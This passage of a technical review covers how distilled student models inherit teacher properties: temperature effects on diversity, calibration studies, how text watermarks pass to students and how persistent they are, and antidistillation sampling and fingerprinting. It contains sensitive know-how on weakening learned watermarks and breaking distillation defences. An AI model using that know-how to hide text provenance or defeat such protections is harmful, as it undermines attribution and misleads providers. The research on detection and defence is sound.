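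*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives direct evidence that real text can repair the damage from truncation. It trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities for real web text. Keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss on real text by 0.11, which is about 12% more perplexity. A top-p of 0.9 raised it by 0.13. Giving 30% of the training weight to the token that actually came next brought the top-128 student's loss back to within 0.01 of that of a student trained on all the probabilities. The real tokens include some of the rare ones that truncation had removed, so the student could learn them.

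A developer who scrapes the web may not know which text is human. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the accumulation strategy assumes people can tell human text from synthetic text. This is less of a problem for a developer who kept an old crawl than for one starting now. Drayson and colleagues tried to address the problem by training a detector and sampling more often from the texts it scored as likely to be human. This prevented collapse in their tests and improved the models when the mixture contained enough human text.

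Verine and colleagues show that raising the temperature often makes a model cover less of the range of good text. A developer therefore may not be able to fix a model that has become too narrow by raising its temperature, although the formula implies that this should work perfectly. Most contexts allow only a few sensible tokens, and a high temperature gives extra probability to all the others. As the temperature rises, coverage typically increases a little and then falls. The researchers recommend training the model for coverage first and lowering the temperature later if necessary.

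### One round with recent models

The effect of a single round is more relevant to most developers, because nobody distils a commercial model nine times in a row without adding other data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for reasoning in *CoT-Factory*. They had recordings of AI agents completing command-line tasks, but not the reasoning behind each action. A model based on Qwen3.5-4B wrote the missing reasoning at one of five temperatures. Another model checked it, allowing up to eight attempts per step, and a student then trained on the result. The table shows the students' results on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts at each.

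| Temperature of the reasoning | Average success | Solved at least once in three attempts | Steps with reasoning that passed the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.7% | 36% | 67.3% |
| 0.3 | 31.3% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 32.7% | 52% | 98.7% |
| 0.7 | 36.7% | 54% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.0% | 58% | 99.8% |

The first row isn't a fair comparison because at a temperature of 0 the model repeats the same mistake on every attempt, which left a third of the steps without approved reasoning. The other four rows have nearly equal shares of steps with approved reasoning, and success still rises steadily with temperature. Zhu and colleagues think that low temperatures show the student only a few of the valid ways to reason about a step. But the difference between 0.3 and 1.0 is only ten successes out of 150 attempts, and the experiment didn't measure how varied the student's own output was. The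 results suggest that low-temperature text is worse training material, at least for this kind of task.

The teacher's text may also be narrow for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared human reviews of 742 books with reviews written by several models. The average sentiment for each book ranged from very negative to very positive in the human reviews, but was very positive for nearly every book in Llama-2-chat's. Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 1.5, or top-p between 0.90 and 1.00, did not fix this. The researchers suspected that the cause was alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers people like. A student of such a model would probably write very positive reviews too, even if the provider had sampled the teacher's text from the unaltered probabilities.

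Distillation doesn't always reduce variety. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral-8x7B on answers that either Llama 2 7B or Mixtral had written to 52,000 general prompts. When Llama 2 7B and Mixtral were each trained on their own answers, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 56 to 64 for both.

### What overconfidence would look like

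A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Researchers usually summarise the errors as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right, and average the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

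Suppose a calibrated teacher gives one answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes the first answer $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 84.5%, of the time. A student that learns this distribution exactly gives that answer a probability of 84.5%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. A second round of sampling at 0.5 and training would raise the probability to 96.7%.

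If both models answer a test at a temperature of 1, the student also looks better to a developer who checks only accuracy. The student is right 64% of the time, while the teacher is right 58% of the time because it often picks the less likely answer.

This example treats the answer as a single token. Three different kinds of probability are involved in practice, and a low temperature doesn't affect them all in the same way:

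- **Token probabilities** are what the formula describes directly.
- **Answer probabilities** say how often a model ends up at a particular answer. If the model reasons first, many different texts can lead to the same answer, so the effect of the temperature on each token doesn't translate into a simple formula for the answer.
- **Stated confidence** is a number or phrase in the text, such as "I'm 70% sure".

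Stated confidence can even go down. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a teacher writes "70%" with probability 0.6, "80%" with 0.3 and "90%" with 0.1, for an average of 75%. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes "70%" more often and the average falls to 72.4%. The student becomes more certain about which number to write, but the number can be lower, so a test of one kind of confidence is weak evidence about the others.

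### What calibration studies have measured

*Distillation Scaling Laws* provides the clearest evidence on token probabilities. It compared two groups of student models with 198 million parameters. One group learned all the teacher's probabilities, and the other learned only the teacher's most likely token at each position, which is what the teacher would write at a temperature of 0. The teachers were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students that learned the full probabilities were also well calibrated, but those that learned only the top token were overconfident. More training data improved calibration in the students that learned the full probabilities and worsened it in the others.

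The overconfident students were calibrated as predictors of the teacher's top choice. Their probabilities were wrong only as predictions of real text, which is less predictable than a model's top choice. Chat or preference training can't explain their overconfidence, because they hadn't had any. But a temperature of 0 is the most extreme setting, and both groups learned from predictions about human text, not from text the teacher had written. The experiment supports the direction of the argument but doesn't show how large the effect would be at a temperature such as 0.7.

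The same paper reports that students learned best at a distillation temperature of 1, out of a range from 0.5 to 10. But that test divided both the teacher's and the student's logits by the temperature during training. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would have the teacher's original probabilities at any setting, so the test can't show whether a low sampling temperature makes a student overconfident.

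The evidence for chat models is less direct. Shimabucoro and colleagues included ECE on two multiple-choice tests among more than 26 measures, and they list calibration among the properties that the source of synthetic data shapes, but they compared teachers, not sampling settings. Their other measures also show that a student doesn't always inherit the changes seen after distillation from its teacher. Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 197 tokens and Mixtral's averaged 148, but after each model was trained on the other's answers, Llama 2 7B averaged 330 and Mixtral averaged 346. Mixtral's worst-case toxicity score also rose from 65 to 87, above the 72 of its teacher, Llama 2 7B. The researchers cite earlier work that suggests a possible reason: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers can weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning could disturb calibration in a similar way, whatever the teacher's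 confidence was.

The source of the training data also affected how the students judged other models' answers. Students trained on another model's text agreed with that model's preferences more often, by up to 13%. Students trained on Mixtral's text moved towards human preferences, while those trained on Llama 2 7B's text moved away from them.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, looked at stated confidence after on-policy distillation. In this method the student writes the text, and it learns from the probabilities that a teacher gives at each step. Here the teacher was the same model with extra help in its context, such as a worked solution. The student had to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing that help, so it could learn to sound as sure as someone who had read the answer. The results for Qwen3-8B on science questions were:

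| Training | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| SDFT, one form of the method | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
| SDPO, another form | 93.5% | 12.9 points |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that stated confidence rose after this kind of distillation in all eight comparisons, across two models, two kinds of task and two forms of the method. But accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank every time. The models were already badly overconfident before this training, and most of the overconfidence that remained could have come from their earlier training. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that this kind of distillation traps models in severe overconfidence.

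The study shows that developers can reduce this overconfidence without giving up distillation. The researchers had the student model answer each question several times, then replaced the confidence stated in the training text with the share of answers that were right. After this change, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on science questions fell to 38.2% with SDFT, 11.8 points below its accuracy, and to 77.0% with SDPO, 3.3 points below. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also improved but remained overconfident by 8 to 23 points.

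Published text could have a similar effect when a provider gives its model hidden documents or search results. The model may have good reason to be confident in its answer, but a student model trained on that answer learns to be confident without seeing the evidence. Setting the temperature to 1 would not remove this effect.

A student can also become overconfident by copying a perfectly calibrated teacher. If the teacher reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a weaker student that reports the same confidence but is right 50% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. None of the calibration studies described here compares students trained on text that one teacher generated at different temperatures, or retests such students after further training, so these studies can't separate the overconfidence added by a low temperature from that created by the student's own later training.

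Even less is known about agents that carry out long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) searched for studies that checked whether a student's confidence in completing a whole task matched how often it succeeded, and found none. The problem could be worse there, because a small early mistake can lead the student into situations that its teacher rarely faced. The teacher's confidence doesn't indicate how well the student will recover from them.

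## Do models learn watermarks, and how little watermarked text is enough?

Student models learn watermarks. Researchers can measure this more precisely than they can measure an inherited temperature, because anyone with the watermark's key knows which tokens it favoured at every position. The amount of watermarked text needed for a detectable effect depends largely on how sensitive the test is. In one experiment, researchers detected a trace when only 5% of a student's fine-tuning text was watermarked, although the effect was far too small to notice in any single answer.

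### How the watermarks choose tokens

The best-studied watermark is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. At each position, the software does the following:

1. It puts the secret key and the last $k$ tokens (the watermark window) through a hash function. The result looks random, but the same input always gives the same result.
2. It uses that result to pick a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the green list.
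3. It adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.

If $p$ is the model's own distribution, and $g(v)$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for all others, the watermarked distribution is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\delta g(v)}}{\sum_w p(w)\,e^{\delta g(w)}}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.25 and $\delta$ is 2. Where many continuations are plausible and green tokens have a quarter of the probability, the watermark raises their share to 71%. But where the model gives 99% to one token that isn't green, the watermark raises the green tokens' share only from 1% to 7%. The watermark therefore has most of its effect where many continuations are plausible.

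To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In text written without the key, the share of green tokens should be about $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 65 of 100 tokens are green, the p-value is about 0.002. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, the share is the same but the p-value is about 1 in 70,000.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a scheme that doesn't touch the logits. The key and the window give every token $v$ its own number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the software writes the token with the highest value of

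$$r_v^{1/p(v)}$$

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities $p(v)$ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the key gives them the numbers $r_v$ of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. Their values, $r_v^{1/p(v)}$, are 0.31, 0.70 and 0.03, so the software writes B, which has the highest value. Averaged over keys, this method preserves the original probabilities. Taking logarithms shows that the winner is the token with the smallest $-\ln(r_v)/p(v)$. If $r_v$ is random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p(v)$. Since the rates add up to one, the chance that token $v$'s event comes first is $p(v)$. The detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ for the tokens in a text. This averages 1 per token in unrelated text and more in watermarked text, because the software tends to choose tokens with high numbers.

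With a fixed key, a model using Aaronson's scheme always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt and can get stuck in loops. Meta's *TextSeal* switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament between candidates. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with $m$ rounds, in which $2^m$ candidates are drawn from the model's own distribution. After "To make soup, you'll need a", about 64% of the candidates would be "pot". In each round, every token has a label of 0 or 1, determined by the key and the window, and a candidate labelled 1 beats one labelled 0. The last candidate left becomes the next token. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have more 1s than expected by chance.

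All these schemes need some freedom in the choice of words. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite working programs under Aaronson's scheme at a temperature of 1. The median p-value was about 0.4, so most of the programs showed almost no sign of a watermark. A student model trained on such programs would presumably learn little of the watermark.

### What a student learns from fully watermarked text

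Gu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B student on 640,000 passages from a watermarked copy of the same model. They then had the student continue the openings of 5,000 news articles for 200 tokens each, at a temperature of 1 and without any watermarking software. The table shows the median p-value of these continuations, which would be 0.5 if they had no watermark.

| Watermark | Window | Teacher's text | Student's text |
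| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list, $\delta = 2$ | 0 tokens | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| Green list, $\delta = 2$ | 1 token | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, $\delta = 2$ | 2 tokens | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2 tokens | $1\times10^{-75}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| Aaronson's scheme | 3 tokens | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 4 tokens | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.3 |

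With a fixed green list (a window of 0), the student's watermark was nearly as strong as the teacher's. With a window of one token, it was still easy to detect in a typical 200-token text. A learned watermark can therefore lead people to attribute the student's text to the teacher.

A median p-value of 0.1 is too high to show that a particular text has a watermark, but it doesn't mean the student learned nothing. A text by the student with the two-token window would have a lower p-value than a text by a human about 74% of the time.

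A wider window gives the student fewer examples of each combination of tokens to learn from. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found the same decline and gave a second reason for it, which is that fewer of the windows researchers encounter when testing the student appeared in its training text. In their experiment, windows of 1, 2 and 4 tokens gave average $\log_{10}$ p-values of −43.7, −10.2 and −1.4 for the green list and −47.2, −18.4 and −2.8 for Aaronson's scheme. The watermark in the training text itself was about equally easy to detect at all three widths.

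The learned watermark also carried over to other kinds of text, though less strongly. Gu and colleagues had prompted the teacher with web pages. When the student trained with the one-token green list continued Wikipedia articles instead of news, its median p-value rose from $8\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. With Aaronson's scheme and a two-token window, it rose from $3\times10^{-17}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. Common word pairs occur in all of these texts, so many of the windows had already appeared in the student's training data.

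A lower temperature strengthens a learned watermark, as it does any preference in the student's probabilities. The median p-value for the student with the one-token green list was about $10^{-6}$ at a temperature of 1 and $3\times10^{-9}$ at 0.5.

Splitting the training text between two keys made the watermark much weaker, as expected from the argument about averaging over keys. The student learned both watermarks faintly, with median p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 for the one-token green list, compared with $8\times10^{-7}$ when all the text used one key.

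Most of these effects are statistical traces that no reader would notice, but Aaronson's scheme with a two-token window causes visible repetition. Because of the loops, 34% of three-token sequences in the teacher's text repeated an earlier one in the same passage. The student's text had the same rate, compared with 3% for the original model. The rate was only 11% when the student instead learned from the watermarked next-token choices for human-written passages. Gu and colleagues suspect that training on whole repetitive passages caused the difference. If so, the student learned to repeat itself from a side effect of the watermark.

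### Finding a trace when little of the text is watermarked

Sander and colleagues asked what happens when someone unintentionally trains a model on watermarked text, and when that text makes up only part of the training data. They call watermarked text radioactive if a model trained on it carries a detectable trace.

They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark (a two-token window, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$). They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B for three passes over mixtures in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs had the watermark. The same teacher wrote the remaining pairs without the watermark, so ordinary resemblance between student and teacher could not explain a difference between the mixtures. The students did about equally well on most benchmarks, whatever the mixture.

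Running the normal detector on the student's answers is a weak test, because they consist mostly of windows for which the student never learned a preference. Sander and colleagues designed two better tests.

The **open test** requires access to the student's weights. The researchers feed watermarked text through the student, record the token it rates most likely at each position, and check whether that token is on the green list for the two preceding tokens in the text. Suppose the text is "To make soup, you'll need a" and "saucepan" is green after "need a". An ordinary model would predict "pot", but a student that had often seen "saucepan" after "need a" might predict "saucepan". A single prediction proves nothing, so the researchers pooled about 225,000.

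The **closed test** needs only the student's answers. The researchers prompted the student with instructions from the watermarked data, collected about 1.5 million tokens of answers, and scored only tokens that followed a window found in watermarked text. After they removed repetitions, about 600,000 tokens remained. With 1% of the training text watermarked, restricting the windows improved detection, lowering the $\log_{10}$ p-value at 75,000 scored tokens from −8 to −12.

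It also mattered whether the researchers had the exact text the student trained on. The table shows how much of that text had to be watermarked for a clear result.

| Test | With the student's training text | With other text carrying the same watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 1% gives p below $10^{-30}$ | 5% gives p below $10^{-5}$ |
| Closed | 1% gives p below $10^{-10}$ | About 10% gives p below $10^{-5}$ |

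One per cent of this data is about 140,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, though the student was trained on it three times. Five per cent is about 700,000 tokens. The right-hand column is more relevant to text scraped or obtained through anonymous accounts, because the teacher's owner wouldn't know which answers the student was trained on.

The effect is small when the p-values are converted back into shares of green tokens. With 225,000 predictions, a p-value of $10^{-5}$ means that about 25.4% of them were green instead of the expected 25%. When all the training text had the watermark, the share was about 30% after full fine-tuning. With Q-LoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, it was about 28%, so training only a small addition to the weights produced a little over half the increase. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times higher raised the share to about 32%. A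 student with 13 billion parameters learned the watermark about as well as the one with 7 billion.

The trace also depends on the language of the test text. Sander and colleagues trained another student on watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles and tested it on Wikipedia in several languages. The $\log_{10}$ p-value was below −50 in English but between −7.8 and −2.1 in four other languages, which share fewer token sequences with the training text.

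### False alarms

When the effect is less than one percentage point, a small flaw in the test can be mistaken for a trace of the watermark. The most common flaw is repetition. Suppose a student often writes "on the other hand". If "other" happens to be green after "on the", every repetition adds another green token to the count, even though they all reflect the same chance event. Copying causes a similar problem. A student with watermarked text in its prompt may repeat some of it, including the green tokens, without having learned the watermark from its training data.

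Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of window and next token only once and ignored windows that had already appeared in the student's context. They ran the tests with and without these rules on a student that had never trained on watermarked text, for which the average p-value should be about 0.5. In the closed test, it was 0.42 with the rules and below $10^{-30}$ without them, so omitting the rules would have produced a false positive with seemingly overwhelming evidence.

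An unlucky key can also cause false alarms. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key that shifts the expected share of green tokens from 50% to 50.5%. This shift doesn't matter in a short text, but it is about as large as the whole effect in the 5% experiment. They tried 50 keys for each setting and kept the one whose p-values on ordinary text were closest to those expected by chance.

The standard test cannot give a valid answer for at least one watermark, WaterMax. WaterMax has the model write several drafts of each short stretch of text without any watermark, then keeps the draft with the most green tokens. This selects passages in which the natural next word is often green. An ordinary model predicts those words too, so it looks as if it had learned the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues tested a model that had never trained on the watermarked text, using about 100,000 tokens.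 The p-value was 0.93 for the green-list watermark, correctly showing no evidence that the model had learned it, but $10^{-6}$ for WaterMax.

The experiment shows only that this test can't distinguish models trained on WaterMax text from models that weren't, which is a narrower claim than the paper's heading, "WaterMax Is Not Radioactive". A student might still learn something from WaterMax text, and comparing it with a student trained on unselected drafts could show whether it does.

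### SynthID-Text and other recent experiments

*TextSeal* tested SynthID-Text, Aaronson's scheme and its own two-key version on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems, with a three-token watermark window. For each watermark, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on the correct solutions, which numbered about 2,000 to 2,400. They then ran the open test on the same solutions, with 1.4 to 2.2 million distinct predictions per student. The p-values were about $10^{-13.5}$ for SynthID-Text, $10^{-25}$ for Aaronson's scheme and $10^{-36}$ for TextSeal.

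All three watermarks passed to the students, but their ranking is less certain. TextSeal had more training text than Aaronson's scheme, and its test gave more weight to positions where the student was unsure. With equal amounts of training text, Aaronson's scheme left the strongest trace. The paper's comparison of scoring methods also gives a p-value of about $10^{-110}$ for TextSeal in what seems to be the same experiment.

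Watermarking also changed which solutions the student was trained on. Aaronson's scheme produced more loops, and the researchers discarded repetitive solutions, so 40% of its solutions passed their checks, compared with 48% without a watermark. Those that passed were shorter, at about 2,400 tokens instead of 3,300 or more. A student trained on them could learn to reason more briefly, even though the watermark itself does not favor short answers.

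In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a stronger result for SynthID-Text, using only the student's answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite existing training sets with the watermark, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the rewritten sets. Each student wrote 100,000 tokens in response to questions from its training set. The researchers scored only the 40,000 tokens where another model's predictions were most uncertain, because a watermark has more influence there.

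| Training set | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | $2\times10^{-172}$ | 0.05 | $6\times10^{-83}$ |
| Dolly (general instructions) | $8\times10^{-32}$ | 0.03 | $9\times10^{-9}$ |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | $2\times10^{-94}$ | $1\times10^{-11}$ | $1\times10^{-49}$ |
| GSM8K (school maths) | $2\times10^{-44}$ | $3\times10^{-40}$ | $7\times10^{-36}$ |

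The trace was strongest in the Llama student on every training set. This may be because it divides text into the same tokens as the Llama model that wrote the watermarked versions, so it trains on exactly the windows that the watermark used. Two of the results for Phi-3 are borderline. The most extreme p-values may be too small, because the formula treats all scored tokens as independent even though answers to similar questions repeat many phrases. But repetition is unlikely to explain such strong results across most of the table.

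These students trained on entirely watermarked data, and the researchers knew what the data was. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tested a case where only some of the data was watermarked. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own private text and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. Two of the 30 participants had text with a green-list watermark, which made up about 6.6% of the data.

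The open test still found the watermark after plain averaging. On web text, the p-value was 0.17 for a model with 70 million parameters, 0.001 for one with 160 million and $2\times10^{-8}$ for one with 410 million. Unlike the comparison between 7 and 13 billion parameters, these results suggest that size matters, at least among very small models. On instruction data, the largest model's p-value was $5\times10^{-24}$. Raising the watermarked share of the web text from 6.6% to 30% lowered the p-value for the 160-million-parameter model from 0.001 to $3\times10^{-14}$.

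Huang and colleagues found no trace of a second watermark, KTH-ITS, which takes its random numbers from a long secret list, one for each position in the text, instead of from the preceding tokens. The p-value stayed near 0.5 at every model size and every share of watermarked data. But Gu and colleagues had found that Llama 2 7B could learn a closely related watermark that uses the same kind of list. Their student's median p-value was 0.0001, the lowest their test could give, even when the teacher could start at any of 256 places in the list. That student was much larger than the models Huang and colleagues tested and was trained only on watermarked text, so Huang and colleagues' result doesn't show that models can't learn this kind of watermark.

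### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, tested whether a watermark can leave a trace under these conditions. They wanted people who write public tests to be able to watermark the questions and then check whether a developer trained on them.

Llama-3.1-8B rephrased the questions of three multiple-choice tests using a green-list watermark with a two-token window, which produced about 500,000 tokens. The researchers then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text, replacing some of the 10,000 training batches with batches of test questions. One such batch contained every question and made up 0.01% of the training.

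P-values were near 0.5 for models that had not been trained on the questions. When the model had been trained on them often enough to raise its score on ARC-Easy, a school science test, by 5%, the open test gave a p-value of about 0.001. A watermark can therefore leave a detectable trace in a model trained from scratch, even when nearly all the other text is unmarked.

This is a favourable case for detection, though. The model was trained on the same questions in batch after batch, and the researchers tested it on those questions. Chatbot answers scattered across the web would mostly be different texts, each used once in training, and the tester usually wouldn't know which ones the developer had collected. Common windows would still recur many times in the student's training data, but the experiment doesn't show how much scattered text would produce the same p-value.

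### How long a learned watermark lasts

The two early studies seem to disagree about whether a learned watermark survives further training. Gu and colleagues took student models that had learned from the teacher's full watermarked probabilities and fine-tuned them on up to about 41 million tokens of ordinary web text, a quarter of the amount used to teach the watermark. The median p-values of the students' 200-token texts rose so much that the researchers concluded fine-tuning had removed the watermark.

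Sander and colleagues took a student model trained on text that was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. This weakened the trace of the watermark, raising the average $\log_{10}$ p-value in the open test from −15 to −8, but the trace was still easy to detect.

The change in the student was smaller than it looks from these p-values. A p-value of $10^{-15}$ corresponds to an excess of 7.9 standard deviations, and $10^{-8}$ to 5.6. If both tests scored the same number of predictions, about 70% of the excess remained after the second round of training. With the usual 225,000 predictions, the remaining excess is about half a percentage point.

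In a 200-token text, half a percentage point is one extra green token, while chance typically moves the count by about six. The median p-value of such texts would be around 0.43, which is hard to tell from the 0.5 of an unwatermarked model. Gu and colleagues looked at the median over separate texts and didn't pool their 5,000 samples into a single test, so they could have missed a trace in their students as strong as the one in the other study. Their experiment does show that the watermark was no longer useful for recognising individual texts.

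Sensitivity may not explain the whole difference. Gu and colleagues used the same collection of web text to teach the student the watermark and then to fine-tune it without the watermark. The fine-tuning text would therefore have contained many of the same windows, followed by ordinary words. The conversations in the other study may have overlapped less with the watermarked text, leaving more of the learned preferences unchanged.

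More recent evidence also suggests that the trace fades slowly. After their Llama student had learned SynthID-Text from the Alpaca data, Zhang and colleagues trained it further on 2.94 million samples without a watermark. The p-value rose from $2\times10^{-94}$ to $3\times10^{-36}$. By the same conversion, and again assuming the tests were equally large, the student kept about 60% of the excess. These experiments don't show whether a watermark learned in pretraining would last until a model's release, because the students learned theirs in fine-tuning and each experiment added only one further stage of training.

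## Can a provider choose a distortion because of what it does to students?

Temperature settings affect students only as a side effect. A provider can also estimate how training on each possible next token would affect a student, and choose tokens accordingly. Researchers have used this method to make students worse and to leave a mark that is easier to detect. Both worked in small fine-tuning experiments, but harming the student also made the teacher much less accurate, and most of the harm to the student disappeared after further work by its developer.

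### Choosing tokens that make a student worse

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and this text is useful to anyone training a competing model. Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling to make it less useful for that training. The provider doesn't know which student will train on the text, so it uses a small model as a proxy student. It also picks a task to protect, such as school maths, and measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on that task.

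Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights. (The formulas leave out the preceding text, which is the same throughout.) One training step of size $\eta$ on the token $x$ would change the proxy's loss by

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on $x$ would make the proxy worse at the task, so the provider wants to write $x$ more often. The sampler draws each token with a probability proportional to

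$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The second term is a logit bias that the software recalculates at every position.

Calculating $\Delta(x)$ directly would take a training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. There is a shortcut. For a small step, $\Delta(x)$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ and $\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)$. The first doesn't depend on the token, so the provider computes it once and stores it as $g$. The inner product is also the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction $g$, which gives the approximation

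$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The provider therefore keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Running each copy once per position gives $\hat\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary. The sampler favours tokens to which the worsened copy assigns a higher probability than the original does.

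Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, trained with LoRA. When the distortion was strong enough to leave students scoring lower than before distillation, the teacher still got about 70% of the problems right. When the researchers raised the temperature instead, the same harm to students came only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to about 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the harm isn't limited to copies of the proxy.

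Some of the effect probably comes from noise, though. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the adjustments among the tokens and flipped their signs, so the adjustments were the same size but no longer targeted. They describe this as a strong baseline.

### What the harm costs and how long it lasts

The distortion makes responses worse for users than an accuracy of 70% suggests. The researchers added a "Final Answer" heading after the teacher's reasoning and scored what it wrote next, so a response could count as correct even if the reasoning was strange. One example, from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, was a question about a painter's sales. The reasoning consisted of stray words such as "fiber" and an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations, and then the teacher solved the problem correctly. At a weaker setting, with 82% accuracy, the reasoning was clear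 and only the last few lines were odd. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher accuracy alone is too weak a test, and that researchers should also check whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

Much of the harm to students also seems to come from visibly damaged text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same three models but cleaned the teacher's text before training. The students then scored above their undistilled level at every strength that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) describe the provider's underlying problem, which is that whatever makes an answer more useful to customers can also make it easier to imitate.

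The harm may not last through later training either. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) continued training their students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. Students that had learned from lightly or moderately altered text caught up almost completely with one that had learned from ordinary text, and did better than one that had not gone through distillation. Only the strongest setting left a lasting gap, which the researchers attribute to the teacher having become very bad. Even the mildest setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by more than they think a provider would accept.

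### Choosing tokens that leave a trace

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted the method for this purpose. They start from the green-list watermark, which students are known to inherit, and choose tokens that should strengthen the student's preference for green ones. At each position, they add $\lambda$ times the following amount to the logit of token $t$:

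$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t\in S] - L\big), \qquad L=\sum_{t\in S} q_t$$

In this formula, $q_t$ is the probability the proxy gives token $t$, not the distorted probability that $q$ stood for earlier. $S$ is the green list, $\mathbf{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and $L$ is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens.

The formula estimates how much training on $t$ would raise $L$. Training on a token raises its logit, and the same rise changes a probability of 30% much more than one of 0.001%. The proxy therefore learns more of the watermark from a likely green token than from an unlikely one. The derivation assumes that all logits are equally easy to change and don't affect each other. This assumption is exact if training changes only the model's last layer, and an approximation otherwise. The proxy has to run only once per position.

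The table compares this with a uniform green-list bias when B and C are green. It assumes that the teacher and proxy agree and that the temperature is 1. It uses a uniform bias of 5 and a $\lambda$ of 64 because the teacher got about 80% of the maths problems right at either setting.

| Token | Original probability | Added by uniform bias | Result | Added by fingerprint | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
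| A (not green) | 60% | 0 | 1.0% | −15.4 | under 0.1% |
| B (green) | 30% | +5 | 74.2% | +11.5 | over 99.9% |
| C (green) | 10% | +5 | 24.8% | +3.8 | under 0.1% |

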